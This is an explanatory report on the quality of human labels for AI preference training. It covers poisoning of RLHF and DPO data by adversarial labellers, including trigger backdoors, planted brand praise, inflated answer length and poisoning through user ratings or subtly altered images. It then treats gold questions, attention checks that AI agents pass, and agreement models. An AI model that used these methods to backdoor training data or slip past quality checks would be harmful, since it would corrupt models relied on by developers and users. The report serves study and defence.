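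Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. These measures make it harder to fake votes, but they would do little about people who vote sincerely on prompts chosen to favour one model. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which would limit how far a large number of similar prompts could move the ranking.

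## Adversarial labellers: deliberate attempts to steer a model

An adversarial labeller gives false labels in order to change the model. Researchers call the deliberate corruption of training data "poisoning". People who rig a leaderboard have a different aim, which is to move a model up the ranking. A spammer may spend the same three seconds on an item as an adversarial labeller, but only wants to get paid and doesn't care how the label affects the model.

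Some adversarial labellers practise general sabotage, which aims to make the model worse overall. Others use targeted corruption to cause a particular change, such as making the model speak favourably of one company. General sabotage takes far more false labels than targeted corruption to have a noticeable effect.

### A contractor who chose the worst answers

In September 2026, a contractor who had helped train models for various AI companies admitted to Cox that they had sabotaged them. The contractor said they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or choose the worst response on purpose. The random choices are spam and the deliberately bad ones are sabotage, so one person can do both. The contractor also doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating responses too. This account comes from one unnamed person, so it can't show how common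 sabotage is.

For general sabotage, the contractor's doubt seems justified. Suppose a share p of honest labellers prefers answer A to answer B, and a share ε of the labels comes from saboteurs who report the opposite of what they think. The share of votes for A is then

p − ε(2p − 1)

Suppose honest labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time (p = 73%) and saboteurs reverse that preference. If one label in 200 comes from a saboteur, A's share of the labels falls to 72.8%. If saboteurs supply 10% of the labels, it falls to 68.4%. If that 10% came from random clicking instead, A's share would be 70.7%, a drop half as large. A stays ahead until saboteurs supply half of all the labels.

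### Who might want to steer a model

A disaffected worker has the easiest access but usually little control, because the platform assigns the items and the worker only chooses between responses. A competitor might pay contractors or rent accounts to make a rival's model refuse harmless requests. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that marketing teams might want a model to praise their products and criticise other companies'. A political group might want the same for its cause.

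In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider a less obvious commercial aim, which is to make a model give needlessly long answers. Many AI companies charge by output length, so these answers cost customers more.

An insider at a data vendor or AI developer is probably the most dangerous saboteur, because they may be able to see the whole dataset, change other people's labels and add new comparisons. Most of the experiments below give the saboteur at least some of these powers. Ordinary users have the least access, but they don't need to be hired to supply labels.

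Some adversarial labellers may think they are improving the model. Wang and colleagues mention the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which almost any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. A labeller who thinks chatbots lecture too much might reject an answer with one sensible warning, even though they think it is the better one, to make the model blunter. A developer would find this corrupted label very hard to distinguish from a sincere minority view.

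### Why a narrow target needs few labels

Suppose a dataset contains n honest comparisons on some topic, and a share p of them favours the kind of answer that a saboteur wants to suppress. Adding k false labels reverses the majority if

k > n(2p − 1)

If 73% of the existing labels on a topic favour one side, a saboteur who wants to reverse the majority has to add opposing labels equal to more than 46% of the existing ones. If the topic makes up 1% of the dataset, adding less than half a percent to the total is enough. Someone who can flip existing labels needs only half as many, because each flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

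Many of the experiments use a trigger word or phrase, as Rando and Tramèr did. Honest labellers have presumably never seen the trigger, so n is zero and the false labels are the only direct evidence of how the model should respond to it. The formula is too simple for a real model, which also learns from similar prompts without the trigger, but it explains why researchers find triggers much easier to plant than a general change in behaviour.

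### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

The early experiments are dated because they used models much weaker than today's. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 false labels, or 0.5% of comparisons, to corrupt the reward model, but they had to falsify about 5% to change the final language model. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found the larger one no more resistant.

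The second stage of RLHF seems to provide the protection, because the reward model then scores new responses that the saboteur can neither write nor label. Rando and Tramèr also suspected that a method that copes with honest disagreement can cope with some dishonesty. They called RLHF "surprisingly robust" and thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. However, 3% was enough when the second stage ran over the data twice, or when the attack targeted only one topic, murder. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels.

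Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make LLaMA-7B write longer answers. Its answers were longer than an untampered model's on 73% of prompts, and their average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). Choosing carefully which labels to flip made the attack stronger and harder to notice. When the researchers instead picked at random among the comparisons that could serve the attack, answers were longer on 57% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the chosen labels.

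Baumgärtner and colleagues added new comparisons instead of flipping existing labels. They added 3,500 to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 (nearly 5%). They aimed to make an 11-billion-parameter model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable way. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, meaning that such mentions became more frequent with training and reached at least 10% of answers.

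Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 favourable cases, the model included the name in at least 95% of its answers, even where it was irrelevant. A developer would surely notice a chatbot that praised Shell in reply to almost every question, so a real attacker would need something subtler. The researchers had also added their text to an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates good answers, so the false preferences weren't the only cause. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the name until most of the answers did. They suggest taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

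Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Like Rando and Tramèr, they tried to make the models give harmful answers after a trigger, and they used the same Anthropic data. They needed false labels on 4% to 5% of comparisons when they picked items at random, much as in RLHF, but only 0.5% when they chose the items well.

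Falsifying 0.5% of the labels, on well-chosen items, had hardly any effect on Llama 2 after two passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers at 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, rising to 3.4 after five passes. Falsifying 4% at random also gave 3.4 after five passes, while 4% on well-chosen items gave 4.2 after only two. Choosing items well required access to the model's internals, which an ordinary contractor would not have, and the most useful items for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models. Without a trigger, the attack needed about 25% of the labels even with well-chosen items, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical.

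### The smallest number of flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels a saboteur would have to flip to produce a given change. In their basic analysis, a reward model has a few thousand adjustable numbers, while a dataset may have over a hundred thousand comparisons, so many different sets of labels would produce the same reward model. Some of these sets require fewer flips than others, and a larger dataset gives the saboteur more room to reduce the number. They derive an upper and a lower bound on the number of flips. The lower bound is more useful to a developer, because no smaller number of flips could produce the change.

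They then tried to achieve the effect of the attack from *RLHFPoison* while flipping fewer than the original 5% of labels. They flipped 20% to 30% fewer labels with 160,800 comparisons, 8% to 13% fewer with 73,907, and no fewer with 3,820. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, it made one small model's answers 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original.

These reductions are fairly modest, since an attack that needed 5% of the labels still needs at least 3.5%. The bounds also assume that the saboteur sees every label and knows the reward model's internals, and that training works perfectly. More reassuringly, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis showing that a saboteur who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them.

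### Results from October 2026

More recent evidence suggests that DPO is less fragile. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of the comparisons in a DPO dataset to make models speak badly of AI. On new prompts about AI, the share of hostile answers rose from 1% to 30% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, but from 1% to only 7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

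Both models had learned the false preference. After training, they gave the hostile response a higher probability than its rival on about 99% of the poisoned comparisons, up from less than 7%. But DPO works on the relative probability of two responses, so a model can learn to prefer the hostile response and still almost never write either one. For example, training might raise the hostile response from one in a million to two in a million and lower its rival from four in a million to one in a million. Wu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the low success rates.

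Attacks succeeded much more often with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model directly imitates example answers. With 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, attacks on two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time. The models and most of the tasks differed from those in the DPO experiments, so the comparison is rough. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so chance could account for some of the gap between 30% and 7%.

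Their main concern is data that developers have a reason to want. The poisoned DPO data raised Qwen2.5's helpfulness score from 58% to 77%, so a developer who judged the dataset by that score would probably keep it. Another version of the attack puts the false answers in a benchmark's answer key. If a developer trains on the test questions, the model learns to repeat the false answers, which match the key and so count as correct.

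### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Aim | Largest model | Method | Share of data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers after a trigger | 13 billion | RLHF | 5% | Succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | 7 billion | RLHF | 5% | Longer on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Praise or criticism of a chosen name | 11 billion | RLHF | 1% to 5% | Succeeded in 18 of 24 cases |
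| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | 7 billion | DPO | 0.5% chosen, or 4% to 5% random | Succeeded |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers without a trigger | 7 billion | DPO | 25% chosen | Matched 50% random |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Longer answers | 13 billion | DPO | 3.5% to 4.6% | 27% to 127% longer |
| Wu and colleagues | Hostility to AI | 7 billion | DPO | 10% | 30% and 7% of prompts |

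Some of the variation in results comes from how studies define success. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the unwanted behaviour appeared in at least 10% of answers. By that standard, the attack on Pythia worked and the one on Qwen2.5 failed, although Wu and colleagues describe both as limited. Some aims are also harder to achieve than others. Making answers somewhat longer takes only a small change in the model, whereas making it harmful in general requires outweighing all the honest safety labels in the dataset.

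How much an attacker gains by choosing items carefully depends on the training method. Careful selection cut the required share of corrupted labels by about a factor of eight in DPO, but choosing the most harmful conversations made little difference to Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it from targeted selection. They also found that DPO became more vulnerable with more passes through the data and with settings that let the model move further from its starting point. As a defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes forms of DPO that withstand a limited number of flipped labels.

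Some training doesn't use preference labels, so a saboteur has none to falsify. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses one such method, GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and an automatic rule scores them. But if the rule compares each answer with a reference answer, whoever wrote the reference can still mislead the model.

Model size explains little about how vulnerable a model is to adversarial labels. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a smaller reward model was also vulnerable. Qwen2.5 was less vulnerable than the smaller Pythia, but the two models differ in much more than size.

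### Poisoning through ordinary users' ratings

A user who clicks a thumbs-up button can also be an adversarial labeller. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user with no special access could change a model for everyone, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. They made models adopt false facts, write less secure code and repeat plausible but invented financial news. Preference training could therefore change what a model treated as true, although people often think of it as shaping a model's manners.

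The formula for narrow targets suggests why one user might be enough. If nobody else has asked about an invented company, n is zero and the saboteur casts the only votes on it. A hundred such votes among a million would be a corruption rate of 0.01%, which would look negligible in any overall measure of data quality.

The attack depends on the developer training on users' ratings without filtering them well. Rando and Tramèr warned in 2023 that preference data is already hard to check, and that automatically using feedback from millions of untrusted users could make checking it harder. A developer could limit how much any one account contributes, but a person with many accounts could get around that. The developer could also require several unconnected users to support a factual change before training on it, but would then lose honest corrections on obscure subjects, where perhaps only one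 user knows the answer.

### Honest labels on altered items

An attacker can also leave the labels alone and alter the items. Jian and Yang (2026) did this in *DPOison-VL*, with models that answer questions about images. For example, a poisoned comparison showed a green traffic light with two responses, one calling it green and the other calling it red. The label correctly marked "green" as the better response. But the researchers had changed the image in ways a person would be unlikely to notice, so that training on it would teach the model something false about other images.

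Adding about 250 such comparisons, equal to 2% of the clean dataset, made a 2-billion-parameter model call red lights green in 98% of new, unaltered photographs, compared with 1% without tampering. The poisoned model still identified 97% of green lights correctly, and its scores on two general tests of image understanding hardly changed. The same share of poisoned data made the model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden in 80% of photographs.

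False labels, made by openly flipping preferences, did about as well in the same tests, with 98.5% for the traffic lights and 84% for the politicians. An attacker therefore loses very little by keeping every label honest, and the attack becomes much harder to detect because someone who checked the labels would agree with all of them.

The corruption rate ε in this dataset is zero by the definition used so far, because each label records what the labeller really thought of the image. A dataset with a low ε can still be dangerous, because ε measures only whether developers can trust the labels as judgements. The defence has to start with where the items came from and who could have changed them. The attacker in this experiment also needed the internals of the model the developer started from, which are public for open-weight models but not for most leading ones.

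The boundary is less clear for text. In many of the comparisons that Baumgärtner and colleagues added, the preferred response was a fluent answer that also praised a company, and the rejected one was an answer people had already disliked. An honest labeller might well have made the same choice. In that case the attack works through the choice of responses in the dataset, so replacing the labeller would not help.

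### What is missing at production scale

None of these studies attacked a production model, and the largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters. Most experiments used one public dataset and a single training run, whereas a leading developer combines many sources of data and may check them repeatedly. Rando and Tramèr left larger models and better data to future work.

It is not known whether a saboteur needs to control a fixed share of the labels or a fixed number. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, 5% is about 2,100 comparisons, which one person could label in about a month of full-time work at five minutes each. In a dataset of a million comparisons, 5% would be 50,000, or about two years' work. Their results suggest that the share matters more, because poisoning 3% of the data and training for two passes had less effect than poisoning 5% and training for one. If that holds for larger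 models, a big dataset protects well against broad attacks. It protects much less against attacks on rare topics, because even a huge dataset may contain only a few honest comparisons about a small company or an obscure drug.

Attackers in experiments also often know the dataset, the model or both, so a contractor who sees only one assigned item at a time would probably need more false labels than the table shows. But a saboteur could label almost everything else honestly, and random checks would rarely find the few false labels.

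The contractor's admission is evidence that people try to sabotage training, but not that they succeed. A successful attack might go unnoticed, since Rando and Tramèr's reward models trained with 10% of the labels falsified still did well on ordinary prompts.

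## Gold questions: checking labellers against known answers

The simplest way to catch a careless labeller is to ask questions whose answers the developer already knows. The developer mixes these gold questions, unmarked, into ordinary work and compares the labeller's answers with the known ones. The developer then uses the score to decide whether to pay a bonus, give a warning or stop using that person's labels.

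An attention check is cruder, because it tells the labeller which option to pick. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected judgements of posts about well-being, researchers put three such checks in each bundle of 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. Someone who passes has read the instruction, but may not have understood the task or thought about the other posts. The researchers also took separate measures against AI use, including blocking known AI browser agents and flagging people who selected and copied the text. As *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* points out, removing people who fail attention checks doesn't guarantee that the remaining data are good. Checking whether they are may require testing the same people again.

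### Making gold questions

The people who supply the known answers can be wrong. For *SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions in a particular style, the researchers labelled a few clear examples themselves to use as gold questions. The platform, CrowdFlower, required workers to get at least 70% of these right. The researchers revised or dropped gold questions that workers kept getting "wrong". Workers could also challenge a gold answer, and some did so successfully.

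The researchers then made more gold questions from items on which all three workers had agreed. This takes little effort, but it works well only if the workers judge independently. If all three copy the same AI, its mistakes become gold answers, and the developer will penalise honest labellers for contradicting them.

Subjective tasks can use a similar check, with questions on which nearly all earlier labellers agreed. In their experiment on AI suggestions, Schroeder and colleagues used such questions to check that people understood the themes they were tagging. For the New York conversations, they chose four questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier labellers had agreed, and mixed two of the four into each person's 20 items.

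CrowdFlower never showed the same gold question to a worker twice, so the number of gold questions limited how much work each person could do. If one item in five is gold and the developer has 20 gold questions, a worker can label at most 80 ordinary items.

Gold questions also use up paid time that could have produced new labels. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates, such as prices, where each worker tends to guess too high or too low. If a worker answers ℓ items and k of them are gold, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

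(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Adding gold questions lowers the top of the fraction by revealing each worker's bias, but it also lowers the bottom by displacing useful work. The best number of gold questions, k, is roughly the square root of ℓ, the number of items a worker answers, so a worker who answers 100 items should get about 10. With 1 or 50 gold questions instead of 10, the error would be about 65% larger. The rule assumes that workers don't change their behaviour in response to the test, so it suits honest people with biases better than people who might cheat.

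### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose each labeller answers ten gold questions with two options each, and the pass mark is eight. A careful labeller who is right 90% of the time passes if they make no more than two mistakes, which has a probability of

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.93

Ten questions can be answered with no mistakes in one way, with one mistake in 10 ways, and with two mistakes in 45 ways. A guesser therefore gets at least eight right in 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of answers, or about 5% of the time. Someone who works carefully on half the items and guesses on the rest is right 70% of the time and passes 38% of the time.

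| Pass mark out of ten | Careful labeller passes | Careful on half the items | Guesser passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 85% | 38% |
| 7 | 99% | 65% | 17% |
| 8 | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| 9 | 74% | 15% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

A pass mark of eight removes most pure guessers. If 150 of 1,000 labellers guess and the rest are careful, the test removes about 142 of the guessers, leaving them as 1% of those who pass. It also removes about 60 careful people, roughly 30% of everyone the developer rejects. A failed test therefore justifies looking more closely at someone's work, but it is a poor basis for accusing them of cheating.

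The test is much worse at catching labellers who are careful only some of the time. Raising the pass mark to nine cuts their chance of passing to 15%, but it also fails a quarter of the careful labellers. The only way to reduce both errors is to ask more questions. With 40 gold questions and a pass mark of 32, careful labellers pass 98% of the time, those who are careful on half the items pass 11% of the time, and a guesser passes about once in 11,000 attempts.

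### Why labellers' reactions weaken longer tests

These figures treat each labeller's habits as fixed, but under the bonus contract that Liu and colleagues analyse, labellers adjust their effort to the test. The company pays the bonus, W_b, if its estimate of θ, the share of items that get full attention, is high enough. Its estimate is the value that makes the labeller's gold answers most probable. If careful work is right 90% of the time and guessing 50%, a labeller who gets a share x of the gold questions right has an estimated θ of

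(x − 0.5) / 0.4

Seven right out of ten gives an estimate of 0.5, and a pass mark of eight requires at least 0.75.

A careful labeller might consider guessing on 15% of the items. With ten gold questions, this lowers the chance of passing from 93% to 79%, which may well outweigh the saved effort. With 400 gold questions and a pass mark of 320, the chance drops only from almost 100% to 99%. To keep effort up, the company has to move the pass mark closer to a careful labeller's usual score, but then some careful labellers will again fail through bad luck.

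Liu and colleagues calculate how much of the benefit of a longer test survives. Let n be the number of gold questions and d the margin by which the labeller's effort exceeds the pass mark. In the simplest case, where each gold answer gets a score that varies around the labeller's effort in a bell curve, a little extra effort raises the expected bonus at a rate of

W_b × √(n/2π) × exp(−nd²/2)

The labeller stops adding effort when this gain equals the burden of trying slightly harder. Because that burden doesn't depend on n, the exponential term has to shrink about as fast as √n rises, which makes d approximately √(log n / n). The random error in the company's estimate is about 1/√n, so the labeller's margin of safety is only about √(log n) times the typical error, or 1.5 times for ten questions and 2.1 times for 100. Because this margin grows slowly, the chance of failing falls only in proportion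 to 1/√(n log n).

If labellers' habits were fixed, the chance of failing would fall exponentially as the number of questions rose. With a pass mark of 80%, a careful labeller's risk would drop from 7% with ten questions to less than 0.1% with 100. If labellers adjust their habits, the same increase in questions cuts the risk by a factor of about 4.5. That figure is only a rough guide, since the formula describes large numbers of questions, but Liu and colleagues also prove that no bonus contract of this kind can guarantee a faster rate.

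Careful labellers could still lose the bonus through bad luck, and because they dislike that risk, the company has to pay them more to take the job. If labellers didn't mind risk, the company would need only one gold question with a large enough bonus. The company could also drop the pass mark and pay for each gold answer separately. Its loss would then shrink faster, in proportion to 1/n, but Liu and colleagues argue that it would have less control over how much effort labellers make.

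### Certain answers in an ordinary format

Liu and colleagues draw two practical criteria from their model. First, gold questions should have answers that are close to certain, because if thoughtful people split evenly on a question, a considered answer looks the same as a random one. Second, gold questions should have the same format as ordinary items. A labeller who can recognise them can concentrate on them and neglect everything else, and the score then overstates the effort put into the rest of the work.

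Preference comparisons rarely have certain answers, so Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find pairs that do. The developer picks the pairs where the model is most confident which response people prefer, and experts then check the selection. For the tenth of pairs where the model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded one more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. GPT-4 rather than people supplied the ratings in one of the datasets, which makes the match slightly less reassuring.

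They tested the second criterion on Prolific with 90 labellers, who each judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions. Half of the labellers got real gold questions, chosen by the method above. The other half got the same two comparisons with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and named the response to pick. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus worth half as much if they got both gold questions right. Liu and colleagues then measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers:

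| Type of check | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold questions separated good labellers from poor ones somewhat better, as the theory predicts. But the experiment had only 45 people in each half and seven comparisons per person, so chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two gaps by about five points, and the observed difference was four. There were also only two gold questions, and a guesser gets both right a quarter of the time.

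One of the attention checks told labellers to select the more harmful response, although the general instructions asked for the safer one. A conscientious labeller who followed the general instructions would have failed this check, which may partly explain why labellers who failed the attention checks were still fairly accurate.

### Showing labellers the right answer

Gold questions can also be used to train labellers. With visible gold, labellers answer a gold question as usual, then immediately see the correct answer and their own mistakes. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested this on Mechanical Turk, where workers drew boxes around every face in photographs containing up to 14 faces. The score for each face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, as a percentage of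 the total area the two covered. A missed face scored zero.

Without feedback, the average score was 73.7. It rose to 75.5 when workers saw one visible gold question for every four ordinary photographs, and to 79.3 with an improved version that tested workers often at first and less often later, displayed their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked anyone who had a low average and failed three gold questions in a row. Several other remedies lowered the score, including paying in proportion to the number of faces and dividing a photograph among several workers. Whether the feedback came with a bonus for good work or a warning about poor work made no significant difference.

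Some of the improvement was probably due to which workers stayed. Workers could stop whenever they liked, and many in the visible-gold groups left after a few photographs, which Hettiachchi and colleagues attribute partly to the checks. The developer gets better labels either way, but a project that needs a wide range of opinions might lose people whose views it needs.

Visible gold suits tasks where labellers can be plainly wrong, such as drawing a box in the wrong place. On a subjective question, such as which response is warmer, the feedback would teach labellers the developer's opinion. They might then report that opinion instead of their own, so the check itself would corrupt the labels. A gold question is also no longer secret once a labeller has seen the answer, so the developer needs a steady supply of new ones.

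### Where gold questions fail

Since preference comparisons often have no true answer, a developer might treat one person's choice as the gold answer. But professionals in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time, and at that rate a careful labeller would match at least eight of ten gold answers only 41% of the time. If the developer uses only clear-cut comparisons, the test is fair, but it could miss a labeller who judges the obvious cases properly and guesses on the close ones, where human judgement is most useful.

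Most workers can fail a gold question that looks easy. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions. Each worker's ten items included two with planted errors, such as a Dubai hotel with views of the Hudson River. Only 24% passed both checks, even though the workers had good approval records and those who passed earned over 50% more per hour. Many workers marked correct statements as errors, perhaps because they couldn't find the supporting detail in a long description. In an earlier, simpler version of the task, with one planted error, about two-thirds passed. A low pass rate may reflect a difficult task as much as careless workers, so a developer should try gold questions on people it knows to be careful before using them to judge others.

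The language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the check that most of the workers failed. A labeller who hands the work to a chatbot can therefore do better on gold questions than an honest person. If 10% of labellers use a model that always passes, and 24% of the others pass, then AI users make up 32% of those who pass. Choosing gold questions with a reward model could make this worse, because the comparisons that are easiest for one AI model are probably easy for others too.

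Attention checks offer little protection against AI either. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks over 6,000 trials, as reported in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 possible tests for AI on agents and on 211 people who were watched in person. Five tests worked well, and none was an ordinary attention check. The best one was based on how respondents typed. Some of the other tests misclassified more than 16% of the real people as AI.

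A developer could look for gold questions that popular chatbots get wrong and people get right. These would expose labellers who copy a chatbot's answers, but they are hard to find and may stop working when a new model comes out.

Gold questions also depend on labellers not knowing which items they are. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that colluding workers can recognise gold questions, although the workers in their experiment did not neglect the other items.

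A labeller who wants to steer a model may not need to recognise the gold questions. Suppose an adversarial labeller gives false answers on one topic that makes up 2% of the items, and judges everything else as carefully as an honest labeller who is right 90% of the time. If the developer draws ten gold questions at random from all topics, there is an 82% chance that none of them concerns the target topic. Even if one does, the labeller can get it wrong and still reach the pass mark of eight. The adversarial labeller passes 90% of the time, compared with 93% for an honest one. Adding gold questions on sensitive topics would help if the developer guessed the target correctly, but a labeller who suspected a test could answer those questions honestly.

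## Agreement models and peer prediction: judging labellers against one another

Gold questions need known answers, and most preference comparisons don't have them. But a developer often has several people's answers to the same item. If careful people tend to converge on the truth and careless people tend to disagree with one another, the pattern of agreement should show who is careful.

### Kappa and its blind spots

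Suppose two labellers, A and B, mark the same 1,000 outputs as harmful or harmless:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 50 | 90 |
| A: harmless | 90 | 770 |

They agree on 820 outputs, or 82%. But each of them marks 86% of outputs as harmless, so chance agreement is well above the 50% of two coin-tossers. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would choose "harmful" on 0.14² of the outputs and "harmless" on 0.86², which adds up to about 76%. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement in this way, from each labeller's own habits:

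κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.759)/(1 − 0.759), or 0.25, which is only "fair" by a common rule of thumb.

But these are the numbers to expect from two independent labellers who are each right 90% of the time, if 5% of the outputs are harmful. If half the outputs were harmful, the same two people would have a kappa of 0.64. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, warn that accurate labellers can have a low kappa when one category dominates. They also point out a worse problem, that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a perfect kappa of 1. So do two people who paste in the same chatbot's answers. Because kappa describes a pair, it can't show which of the two is wrong when they disagree.

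### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method for telling good labellers from bad ones comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on patient records, where doctors who take the same patient's history may record different things and nobody knows which version is true.

Their model gives each labeller a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often that person gives each answer for each possible true answer. With two categories, it comes down to the sensitivity and specificity used in the spammer score. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one labeller's answer gives no further information about another's. The probabilities can then be multiplied:

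P(truth is c, given the labels) ∝ π_c × θ₁(c, y₁) × θ₂(c, y₂) × …

Here π_c is the share of items whose true answer is c, y₁ is the first labeller's answer, and θ₁(c, y₁) is the chance that this labeller gives that answer when the true answer is c. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each product by the sum of the products over all possible true answers.

An example from Passonneau and Carpenter, adapted here to harm labels, shows how the majority's label can be the less likely one. Suppose 20% of outputs are harmful, and two of three labellers mark an output as harmful. The first marks 75% of harmful outputs as harmful but also 40% of harmless ones, and the second marks 65% and 30%. The third, who marked the output as harmless, catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly marks 20% of harmless ones. Multiplying the share of outputs in each class by the probabilities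 of the three labellers' marks gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or about 0.010, for "harmful" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.077, for "harmless". The output therefore has only an 11% chance of being harmful, partly because harmful outputs are rare and partly because the first two labellers often mark harmless outputs as harmful.

A developer could work out the correct answers from the labellers' confusion matrices, or the matrices from the correct answers, but starts with neither. The developer therefore begins with a guess at the answers, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps. The first step calculates each labeller's confusion matrix as if the current guess were correct. The second uses those matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

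### One round by hand

In this example, labellers A, B and C read the outputs and D doesn't. "H" means the labeller marked the output harmful, and a dash means harmless.

| Output | A | B | C | D | Chance of harm at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | H | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | H | H | H | H | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | H | H | H | – | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | – | H | H | – | 50% | 81% |
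| 5 | – | H | – | H | 50% | 19% |
| 6 | – | – | – | H | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | – | – | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | – | – | – | – | 0% | 0% |

The majority vote settles every output except 4 and 5, where it is tied. The chances of harm at the start add up to four harmful outputs. C marked outputs 1 to 4 as harmful, which account for 3.5 of the four, so C's estimated sensitivity is 3.5/4, or 87.5%. The same calculation for everyone gives:

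| Labeller | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 75% |
| C | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| D | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The second step can now break the ties. On output 4, B and C chose "harmful" and A and D chose "harmless". If the output is harmful, the probability of those four answers is 0.25 × 1 × 0.875 × 0.375, or 0.082. If it is harmless, the probability is 1 × 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.625, or 0.020. The two categories are equally common, so the chance that output 4 is harmful is 0.082/0.102, or 81%.

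The first estimate of D's accuracy is too high because D's own votes helped to create the ties. Repeating the first step with the new probabilities lowers D's estimated sensitivity and specificity to 55%, and further rounds bring them towards 50%. These estimates identify D as the spammer without using any known answers. At 50%, D's label has no effect on the result because it multiplies both products by the same number.

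Eight outputs are far too few in practice. After one round, the model already estimates A's false-alarm rate as zero. Passonneau and Carpenter avoid such extreme estimates by adding a small fraction to every count.

They used the model to infer which meaning a word had in each sentence, based on labels from up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. For most sentences, the model assigned a high probability to one meaning, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. The crowd's labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But the model calculates these probabilities from its own assumptions, so if those are wrong, it can assign a high probability to the wrong meaning.

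### Why agreement can reveal reliability

A simpler version of the model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the two answers are equally common and each labeller has a single accuracy, p, whichever answer is true. Let a be twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1, so that a is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers. If errors are independent, then

a₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

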